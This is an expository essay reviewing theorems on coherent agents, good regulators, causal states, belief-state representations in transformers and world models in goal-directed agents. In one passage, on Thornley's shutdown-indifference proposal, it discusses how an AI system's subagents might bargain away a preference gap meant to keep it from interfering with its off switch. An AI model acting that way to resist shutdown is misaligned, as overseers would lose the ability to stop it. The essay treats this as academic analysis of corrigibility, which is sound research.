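The argument for contracts depends on conditions that Wentworth and Lorell mostly list. The members must agree on how likely each offer is. In the small committee, member 1 loses when B replaces A−, and member 2 loses when A replaces B. If member 1 expects mostly offers of B and member 2 expects mostly offers of A, there may be no probabilities that both will accept, although they could then bet on their disagreement. The members in the pizza example also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This would be odd for a person, but it makes sense if a designer, evolution or gradient descent sets the preferences beforehand. If the members plan ahead while trading, the value of holding a mushroom pizza changes with the time left and news about other traders, so they have to agree on a whole policy.

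The contract must also be binding. In one of Soares's examples, Ann and Bob know that the next offer will give one of them $1,000,000 and cost the other $1, with each equally likely to win. Both should agree in advance to accept it, but once the offer arrives, the loser would save $1 by vetoing it. If they can make side payments, the winner can compensate the loser. Soares thinks that sufficiently intelligent participants would keep the agreement even without side payments, but this relies on a disputed theory of rational choice.

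Wentworth returned to the question because of Thornley's proposal for AI systems with no preference about when they shut down. If such a system worked like a veto committee, its members might bargain away the preference gap meant to keep it from interfering with the off switch. Petersen's theorems weaken this conclusion, because an agent can avoid dominated plans in a known sequence of choices while keeping its gaps for later ones. The pizza argument shows that a group can gain by agreeing to accept certain trades, but not that it must adopt the same ranking for every future occasion.

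In the dialogue, Wentworth largely concedes the point about what clever, well-coordinated participants would do, but he notes that the pancreas and the thalamus still won't start trading ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, at their own prices. Soares agrees that many real systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at collecting available gains. Selection can act against vulnerability to money pumps as soon as something exploits it, but correcting missed gains requires selection to produce a way for the parts to make and keep an agreement.

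## Regulators and predictors: what they must keep track of

In a market of Kelly bettors, the distribution of wealth works as a belief about whose forecasts are right. Much simpler systems also need some record of the world to perform well, and several theorems specify what that record must distinguish. Some of these theorems apply to regulators, which act to control an outcome, and others to predictors, which only forecast.

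One example fits most of them. Someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it twice. One coin, the heads coin, lands heads 80% of the time, and the other, the tails coin, lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that the chosen coin is the heads coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4.

| Flips | Chance of these flips | Probability of the heads coin | Chance that the next flip is heads |
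|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| HT | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TH | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TT | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that anyone who designs a good enough regulator has to build a model of what it regulates. They added that a brain regulates its owner's survival, so it must learn by forming models of its environment.

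In their proof, the system is in a state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator receives S directly. It succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) · log₂ P(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcome becomes less predictable.

Suppose the regulator is a machine that reads a label on the coin and names the coin, so the outcome is "right" or "wrong". If it always names the heads coin correctly but guesses when it sees the tails coin, it is right three quarters of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. Since "right" is already the more common outcome, naming the tails coin correctly more often lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when the machine is always right.

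The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator's responses to one state lead to two different outcomes, moving probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but choosing between them at random doesn't lower the entropy further, and Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the response is a function of the state, R = h(S), which is all they mean by a model.

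The function can be constant. If the machine may also stay silent, giving the outcome "no answer", then a machine that is always silent has an outcome entropy of zero. It therefore counts as a good regulator, and so as a model of the coin. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) also notes that a good regulator can ignore the system's state, and treats the theorem as a result about entropy that has little bearing on models.

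A machine that names the wrong coin every time counts as a good regulator too, because low entropy only means that the outcome is consistent. The same explanation includes a borrowed example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. One defender of the paper answered that a good regulator was only meant to keep its output regular. Conant and Ashby do define it this way, but this makes the theorem much less relevant to brains, which have to keep the organism alive and not just produce a predictable result.

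The machine also never has to infer the answer, because the label contains it. Conant and Ashby remarked that one could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting what counts as a model.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first hid S from the regulator, which must now respond to some data X, here the two flips. He also replaced low entropy with high expected utility. The best response then depends on the data x only through the posterior, P(s|x), as with the gardener's forecasts. HT and TH give the same posterior, so an optimal regulator with no needless variation responds to them in the same way, as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded the flips.

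Wentworth wasn't sure that this would still hold if the aim were low entropy, because the best response to one set of flips can then depend on the responses to others. If the machine names the likelier coin after both HH and TT, it is right 80% of the time and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If it switches to the less likely coin only after TT, it is right half the time and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Naming the less likely coin every time brings the entropy back to 0.72 bits. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that the result holds anyway. Randomising between two responses with different effects always gives a higher entropy than the better of the two, so an optimal regulator can still do without randomness. Both versions of the result are behavioural constraints.

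Wentworth split the regulator's information into two batches to derive a constraint on what is inside the regulator. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y and chooses its response based on M and Y. In his description, Y determines which game the regulator faces. The regulator must play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible.

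Suppose the machine watches the two flips and is later offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is the heads coin. The price, Y, is either 30 cents or 70 cents. After HH, the machine should buy at either price. After one head and one tail, it should buy at 30 cents but not at 70, and after TT it should never buy. Its memory therefore needs at least three states. If it used the same state for HH and HT, it would make the wrong decision at 70 cents after one of them. HT and TH can share a state because the machine should make the same decisions after both. Recording their order as well would increase the information in memory from 1.58 bits to 1.90 without earning the machine any more money.

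In general, a plan r assigns a response to each possible Y, and its expected utility after data x is

Σ_y P(y) · Σₛ P(s|x) · U(r(y), s, y).

Two sets of data with the same posterior therefore have the same best plan, so the smallest memory stores them as the same state. For the converse, Wentworth assumes that for any two different posteriors, some game has different best responses. Data with different posteriors then need different plans, and since the regulator can only get its plan from M, M must differ too. The states of the smallest optimal memory thus match the posteriors one to one.

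The conclusion depends on how varied the games are. If every ticket cost 30 cents, the machine would have the same plan after HH as after HT, and two memory states would be enough, one for TT and one for everything else. With enough different prices, some price falls between any two different posteriors, so the memory has to distinguish every posterior from the others.

The requirement to match the posteriors one to one determines which situations the memory must distinguish, but not how it represents them. A counter that shows 0, 1 or 2 heads satisfies the theorem, although it doesn't contain the number 0.94 or any rule for calculating it. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has a separate memory. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind follow from the basic statistical fact that the posterior is the smallest summary of the data that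 loses nothing relevant. Wentworth agreed about the original theorem and, to some extent, about his own.

Readers of Wentworth's post were most interested in trained neural networks. In one reader's summary, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, and Y is a new input such as an image to classify. Another suggested that as training continues, a network will increasingly store whatever distinctions have affected its performance so far. Wentworth accepted the outline but warned that someone would have to identify each variable for each type of network.

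The requirement of a minimal memory is harder to meet. Brain tissue uses energy, so natural selection puts some pressure on animals to lose useless memories. But a network has a fixed number of weights, and under standard training, storing less information in them saves nothing. Without that pressure, the theorem still implies that an optimal network separates data that require different plans, but the network may also store much that it doesn't need. Optimality is also a strong requirement, but later work recovers models of the environment from policies that are only nearly optimal.

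### A thermostat that adds up its errors

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the cause of a disturbance. Most thermostats respond to an error that has already happened, a method Conant and Ashby considered primitive. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Sensors in the skin do better because they detect cold air before it affects the blood.

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control theory, the internal model principle, which applies to regulators that work from errors. Suppose a house loses 1 kilowatt of heat for every 10°C of difference between inside and outside. Keeping it at 20° when it is 0° outside takes 2 kilowatts. A simple thermostat that supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below 20° settles at about 18.2°. It can't hold the house at 20°, because at 20° it would supply no heat.

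A thermostat with integral control adds up its errors over time. It raises the heater's power while the house is too cold, lowers it while the house is too warm, and holds it constant when the error is zero. The house settles at 20° with the heater at 2 kilowatts. If the temperature outside drops to −10°, the house cools for a while and then returns to 20° with the heater at 3 kilowatts.

Any thermostat that removes the error completely needs something like this running total. Once the house is at 20°, the thermostat's only input is an error of zero, whatever the weather, yet it has to supply 2 kilowatts in one kind of weather and 3 in the other. So something inside the thermostat must differ between the two, and must keep its value while the error is zero. In the integral thermostat, this is the running total, which ends up matching the cold outside even though the thermostat has no outdoor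 sensor.

The principle extends this to disturbances that change in a regular way. To cancel one exactly, the controller must contain a part that can generate the same pattern by itself. If it gets steadily colder outside, a thermostat with one running total will always be slightly behind unless it has a second total that adds up the first. For a daily cycle of warm and cold, it needs a part that oscillates with a 24-hour period. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* proves a version of this for linear systems by showing that the target signal appears as a mathematical factor in the controller.

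This is a structural constraint, but it applies only if the error has to disappear. One critic of the regulator theorems objected that a room thermostat works well without modelling anything. That is true if the thermostat only has to keep the room within a degree or two of the target, because it can do so by switching the heater on and off, without keeping a record of the weather.

### When an observer can ascribe beliefs

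Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, change what it means to have a model so that their theorem covers even the on-off thermostat. They consider deterministic systems that change in steps. A situation combines a state of the regulator with a state of its surroundings, and an observer decides which situations count as good. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set of good situations that the combined system never leaves once it is in one of them. They call this a regulating set.

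Suppose a thermostat switches its heater on when the room falls to 19° and off when the room rises to 21°, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The room warms by a degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The system cycles through four situations: on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 21° and off at 20°. If 19° to 21° counts as good, all four situations are good and form a regulating set.

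The observer can now use the list to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°. When it is off, the belief is 20° or 21°. These beliefs also change correctly as the room heats. A minute of heating brings a room at 19° or 20° to 20° or 21°. At 21° the heater goes off, and the "off" belief includes 21°. At 20° it stays on, and the "on" belief includes 20°. In the second case, a careful reasoner would know that the temperature was exactly 20°, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information, as long as its new belief includes every possibility that its old belief and the evidence leave open.

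Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that update consistently. A set of situations is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs read off from it update consistently, include only good situations, and are not all empty. The proof is short because the regulating set and the beliefs contain the same pairs of states, arranged differently.

The theorem has almost no assumptions and excludes almost nothing. Even a doorstop is a good regulator of a door, although it has only one state and its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. They say the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the system, because someone who counted different situations as good, or drew the system's boundary elsewhere, would ascribe different beliefs.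 The theorem shows that a good regulator can be described as if it had beliefs, but it doesn't show that selection favours systems with detailed ones. Wentworth's condition on the games does exclude the doorstop, because under that condition no single response can be best in every case.

The beliefs are also sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached. Either coin can land heads twice in a row, so after HH such a belief would still include both coins. It couldn't distinguish a probability of 0.94 from one of 0.06, as the ticket buyer needs to do.

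### Causal states

A similar question about what to store arises for predictors, which control nothing. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, connects their work with computational mechanics, which studies what a system needs in order to predict as well as possible.

Its central idea is the causal state. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to everything that could follow:

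P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

HT, TH and HHTT are all in the same causal state, because only the number of heads minus the number of tails affects the probability of the heads coin. HH and TT are in two other states. A predictor can therefore discard the record and keep a tally that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail, much like the integral thermostat's running total. After infinitely many flips, the tally would reveal the coin, and only two causal states would remain.

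Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that the causal states are the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Any memory that predicts optimally has to separate histories that belong to different causal states. If it merged HH with HT, it would give the same forecast after both, although the chance of heads is 0.76 after one and 0.50 after the other. It may make finer distinctions, such as between HT and TH, but these require storing more information without improving any forecast.

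This is almost the same as the Gooder Regulator argument, with future flips in place of the games. But a game could reward the machine for naming the first flip, and the machine's memory would then have to distinguish HT from TH. A pure predictor does not need to distinguish them, because no later flip depends on the order of the earlier ones.

AI developers usually train predictors to forecast only the next symbol, but this doesn't let a predictor store less. Suppose a dash always follows the first two flips, and the flipping then continues. A predictor that merged the histories HH and TT after those two flips would still forecast the dash perfectly, but it would do badly on the next flip.

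The argument assumes that the predictor can't look at the past again. A recurrent network fits this assumption because it reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only its internal state. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can look back at every earlier token in its context. It could recount the heads before each forecast instead of storing a tally. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, acknowledge that the theory's implications for transformers are much less obvious, so they treat the idea as a hypothesis to test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead adds a training objective, predicting the network's own next internal state, to make transformers learn such summaries.

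### Belief states in transformers

The experiments use hidden Markov models, which are random sources that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The coin game is a very simple one, whose hidden state never changes. An observer who knows the source's rules but sees only its tokens can calculate a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after token x is

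η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving between hidden states while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries. In the coin game, a head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.1), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.2). A second head gives (0.94, 0.06). *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows how further multiplications give the probability of a future of any length, so the belief state contains everything the past reveals about what comes next.

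Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers that the network's final layer holds at each position. Using linear regression, they found a flat projection of these numbers that matched the true beliefs and reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

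For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief by a linear formula, so a network that represented only its next forecast would produce the same fractal. A better test is another of their sources, which emits two random bits and then a third bit showing whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the true beliefs explained most of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of these states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-token forecasts explained much less (0.31). The researchers could recover the beliefs only from all the layers together, perhaps because the final layer needs only the next forecast.

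The theorem doesn't require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the same source perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Training seems to favour the linear arrangement, and the minimality result doesn't explain why.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer builds these beliefs. Bayes' rule revises a belief one token at a time, but attention, which gathers information from earlier positions, combines all their contributions at once. The researchers therefore predicted that attention would start from the prior and add a separate correction for each token. In the coin game, one head raises the probability of the heads coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Two heads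 would then give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is too large to be a probability, while Bayes' rule gives 0.94.

In networks trained on Mess3, they found a distorted fractal of the predicted shape just after attention, and the correct one after the next stage of processing. The theory also predicted how much attention earlier tokens would get. Mess3's hidden state changes over time, so older tokens are less informative. In one network, the predicted weight was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the measured weights closely matched this prediction.

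These networks were trained only on the output of one source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead tested six open language models trained on ordinary data, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They filled each prompt with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language model has to work out from the prompt both how the source behaves and which hidden state it is in. The researchers fitted a linear map from the models' activations to the true beliefs on a fifth of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the rest. In each model's best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and sources.

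Those figures overstate the evidence somewhat. Activations can contain thousands of numbers per position, and a linear map can often extract a few probabilities from them whether or not the network uses them. Even when each letter in the prompt depended on at most the one before it, the scores were surprisingly high for three of the four families of sources. A more informative test is whether the activations predict the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities do. They did in two families, and the results were mixed in a third. In the fourth, Mess3, no linear test can distinguish the beliefs from the next-token probabilities.

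The researchers also changed the models' activations at the last ten positions, replacing the part that encodes the belief with a belief from another sequence. The models' forecasts moved towards what the new belief implied, most reliably when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief didn't move the forecasts towards the same target. This is evidence that the models use the information, but a belief includes the next-token probabilities, which alone might explain the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The forecasts were good but not optimal. The main model they tested typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

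### What this means for a base language model

A base language model predicts text that depends on far more hidden variables than a coin flip does, including who is writing, what they know and what has already happened in the story. Shai and colleagues compare different users to separate sources, so a model has to infer from the context which user is writing and what state that user is in. We should therefore expect a well-trained base model, DragonGod's example of a powerful system that isn't an agent, to represent this kind of information when it affects later text. It can't represent all of it exactly, because the ideal belief state for ordinary language would have more dimensions than the network's activations. The network must compress it, and nobody has yet worked out which distinctions get lost.

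None of this gives the model a goal. As with the spam filter, the loss is part of the selection process, not the model. After HH, the best forecast for heads is 0.76, regardless of who would gain or lose from heads. Wentworth's theorem requires a utility function to define a regulator's best memory, but the causal states depend only on the source.

A base model may still contain a lot of information about goals. If the text so far is an email from someone trying to sell a car, the seller's aim helps predict the next sentence. That aim is a hidden variable of the source, like the choice of coin, and a model can represent it without having it as a goal.

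## World models in systems that achieve many goals

A pure predictor only needs to track what affects future text. A system that pursues whatever goal its user gives it may need to know more, because different goals depend on different facts about how the world responds to its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could keep observing and reacting to its surroundings without any internal description of them. Several recent theorems address whether this can work for a machine with many goals.

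### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that a system that keeps performing well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

Suppose a warehouse robot sees a lamp that is lit whenever the door below it is unlocked. If nothing ever changes, the robot can treat the lamp and the lock as the same thing. But covering the lamp leaves the door unlocked, while locking the door turns off the lamp. A robot that copes with both changes has to respond to them differently, in a way that depends on whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock.

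The premise already assumes much of the conclusion, because doing well after every such change is close to knowing what every such change would do. A related problem arises when researchers look for world models inside neural networks. They often alter what seems to be a network's representation of the world and check that its behaviour changes to match. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) warns that requiring this response amounts to assuming a causal model from the start, so treating the response as proof risks circular reasoning. The warning is about that method, but the paper supports it with the 2024 theorem, whose premise is just as demanding.

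The theorem is still informative, because a tester can measure how well the robot copes with changes without opening it up, while nobody can see a causal model directly. But the premise covers a great many changes, most of which no one will ever test.

### Either-or goals

The 2025 paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Its "agent" is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the policy always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded errors.

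A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually get to the kitchen, then in the next step turn on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, a policy with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the policy must succeed at least 54% of the time.

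Suppose the warehouse door sticks, and a push opens it with probability 0.3. A tester who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to press either a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence whether a push works, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses.

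| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The tester starts with k = 0 and raises it until the robot switches from red to green. The robot switches at k = 3, so the door typically opens about three times in ten. She needs only the first button press for each k, and could stop the robot before it touches the door.

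A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place. If it pressed green at k = 2, it would have only 62% of the best possible chance, and if it pressed red at k = 3, it would have 54%. A failure rate of 0.5 allows either mistake, and the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4.

In general, let X be the number of openings in N pushes and k* the value at which the policy switches. The failure rate guarantees that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, then puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average NP. Each push counts as two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the button counts as one, so n = 2N + 1. Dividing the distance by N gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate P̂ = k*/N:

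|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The tester can repeat this for every state, action and result, and so work out the whole environment from the policy's choices. Richens and colleagues say this procedure completes a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy given an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal given an environment and a policy. Their procedure finds the environment given a policy and its goals. Because it needs the goals as an input, it can't reveal what a system's goals are.

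### How much the bound guarantees

With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, which allows 50 pushes, the error is at most about 0.075 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, which is larger than P.

Suppose one push in a hundred jams the robot's arm. The chance of no jam in 50 pushes is about 61%, so the best policy already bets on "at most zero jams" at k = 0. A policy built on the assumption that jams are impossible would make the same bet, so the tester's estimate is zero for both. To guarantee an estimate that is off by at most half the true value, she would need a robot this competent at goals of depth 881.

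This limits one use Richens and colleagues hope for, which is to extract a world model from a capable system and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe, even in a domain that people don't understand. The events that matter most for a safety check may be rare, and the theorem allows a competent policy to ignore rare events.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. A policy with a failure rate of 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving a goal, yet at depth 2,001 its choices still determine a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05. With 1,000 pushes, the better button is nearly certain to succeed unless k is close to the average, so a policy that pressed the other one would fall short of even that tenth. The bound wouldn't apply at this depth to a robot that always stopped after 500 pushes, because it would never achieve such a goal.

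### Goals that are one step away

The bound is useless at depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can put any limit on a transition probability by using a policy that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next step". Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

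A less extreme case leads to the same conclusion. If a push opens the door 60% of the time and a kick 50%, the robot will push when its goal is an open door and kick when its goal is a shut one. It would do the same if the figures were 6% and 5%. A one-step policy shows which action is more likely to bring about each result, but such comparisons aren't enough to predict what will happen over several steps.

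### Recovering a model in practice

In their experiments, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained ten systems on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then tested the systems with simpler goals than the theorem's, such as "the door sticks ten times in a row, or it opens k times in a row". For a door that opens 30% of the time, ten failures in a row have a probability of 2.8%. Two openings in a row are more likely, at 9%, and three are slightly less likely, at 2.7%. Again, the value of k at which a system switches from one option to the other reveals the probability that the door opens.

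| Greatest goal depth | Mean error after 500 steps | Mean error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every system failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about any of the systems. The method still worked, and the mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the systems became competent at deeper goals.

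These systems were model-based, however. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. Most of the error left at the greatest depth probably came from the systems' own estimates. After 10,000 steps, a system has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, which is enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a typical error of about 0.03. So the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model from a system's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether a system built without a model ends up with one.

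### Average regret and random choices

Requiring a failure rate to hold for every goal is strict, as the experiments showed. Nayebi requires only that a policy's regret be low on average over a tester's either-or goals. He also allows policies that choose at random, which are common in machine learning.

His argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. A policy that puts weight w on the wrong side wins with probability

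V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best possible chance is V* = ½ + m. Regret is the shortfall as a share of this best chance, so

δ = 1 − V/V* = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the margin is 0.3, the fraction on the right is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A regret of 0.03 then means the policy chooses the wrong bet with probability 0.03/0.75 = 0.04, so its chance of winning is 0.776 instead of 0.8. If the margin is only 0.01, the same regret would let the policy choose wrongly about 76% of the time. Low regret therefore forces correct choices only on bets that aren't close.

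In the door example, the close bets are those with k near the average number of openings, and they make up a shrinking share of all values of k as the number of pushes N grows. The tester adds up the probabilities with which the policy presses red at each k, and so finds roughly where it switches. For any cut-off γ between 0 and ½, Nayebi proves that the average error over all transitions is at most

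t/√N + δ̄/c, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N,

where δ̄ is the average regret, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The first part covers bets with margins below γ, and the second comes from applying the formula for regret to the rest.

The weaker premise gives a much weaker guarantee. For 50 pushes and an average regret of 0.03, the best choice of γ gives a bound of about 0.26 before the last term is added, compared with at most 0.075 from Richens and colleagues' bound at a failure rate of 0.1. Longer goals can't bring the bound down to zero, because c is always below 1, which keeps the bound above the average regret. A policy with low average regret may still do very badly on goals that test a few particular transitions, and making those goals longer won't help.

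Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement that the failure rate hold for every goal but also allows random choices. The theorem then requires δ to be below ½. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a button, and then does its pushes, succeeds half the time. Because the best possible chance of success is at most 1, the robot's failure rate is never above ½, yet nothing about the door can be learned from its choices. With δ = 0.1, 50 pushes and P = 0.5, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12, so the environment can still be estimated when choices are random, though less accurately.

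Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" joins 176 sequences by "or", one for each possible pattern of openings. According to the paper's abstract and introduction, goals that join two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks like (log n)/n, and the result extends to environments the policy observes only in part. Nayebi cites this paper and two others from 2026 as extensions of the earlier work. One of the others is *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*, by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues, which he places among attempts to recover explicit models of fully observed environments.

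A transition table covers what would happen if the robot pushed the door, provided that its choice to push acts like an outside intervention. Nayebi shows that the table need not cover what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose a lamp comes on half the time whichever of two buttons the robot presses. In one version of the machine, a hidden coin flip decides whether the lamp comes on, and the buttons do nothing. In another, the coin flip decides which button works. If the robot pressed the left button and the lamp came on, pressing the right button instead would also have been followed by light in the first version, but not in the second. Both versions have the same transition probabilities, so we can't distinguish them by how well any policy achieves these goals.

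### When part of the world is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what a policy must know if it can't see the full state of its environment. Different hidden states may look the same, so a choice of button no longer isolates a single transition probability. Nayebi answers this by replacing states with tests. A test is a fixed sequence of actions and a result to look for, and the probability of that result depends on what the system has done and seen so far. The system bets for or against the result before the actions begin.

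If the average regret on such bets is low, the policy must mostly bet correctly wherever the margin is large. The tests must include some clear yeses and some clear noes, or a policy that always gives the same answer could pass, a weakness that Conant and Ashby's regulators had.

Correct bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose a sealed crate holds either red or green paint, and the tester asks what the robot will see after opening it. Whether the chance of red is 60% or 90%, the best policy gives the same answer to every question. To find the chance of red, the tester has to offer a choice between betting on red and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, much as Wentworth's different ticket prices forced a regulator to distinguish more beliefs. With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries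 and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one lottery it could be 0.5, which is no better than always guessing 50%.

This recovers one probability for each test and history. If the system's predictions also change by fixed linear rules as new observations come in, the tester can recover those rules from enough such bets. Nayebi expects this to be practical only in restricted settings where the tester can return the system to the same starting point.

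### What the memory must distinguish

The memory theorem has a short proof. Let M be a summary of the history, and suppose that the policy's bets depend on the history only through M. The policy then bets the same way after any two histories with the same summary. Take two such histories and a test that is likely to succeed after one and likely to fail after the other, with a margin of at least γ each time. The weight the policy puts on "yes" is wrong after one history, and the remaining weight is wrong after the other. These two weights add up to 1, so the average regret on the pair is at least c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) as before.

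In the coin game with a dash after the first two flips, the last symbol is the same after HH and TT, but the chance of heads on the next flip is 0.76 after one and 0.24 after the other. The margin is 0.26, so c is about 0.68, and a policy whose memory merges these two histories has an average regret of at least 0.34 on that bet. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, the overall regret is at least 0.034. A policy with a regret of 0.03 must therefore distinguish the two histories in at least some of these cases.

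The theorem doesn't require the memory to separate HH from HT if the only bet is on the next flip. After HT, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so a policy that bets on heads after either sequence loses nothing. M is whatever the policy's choices depend on, so it doesn't have to be a memory in the ordinary sense.

### Blocks, regimes and convergence

Nayebi derives several further results from the memory theorem. One assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about the door and questions about the battery, and that each block contains tests that need opposite bets after different histories. If a block makes up a share p of the evaluation, the memory can merge such histories in at most a fraction 2δ̄/(pc) of that block's cases. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.3, the limit is about 5% for a block that makes up half the evaluation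 and 27% for one that makes up a tenth.

He calls this informational modularity, but it only means that the memory holds the information each block requires. A single number that encodes both the door and the battery would satisfy this, so informational modularity doesn't imply separate internal parts.

Another result concerns hidden conditions, or regimes, that change which bet is right. Suppose the door is usually unlocked during the day and locked at night, and the robot can't see a clock. If the same question comes up in both regimes, with opposite answers and large margins, a low-regret policy must depend on something that distinguishes day from night. The theorem assumes that histories needing opposite bets always come from different regimes. Given that assumption, it follows directly from the memory theorem.

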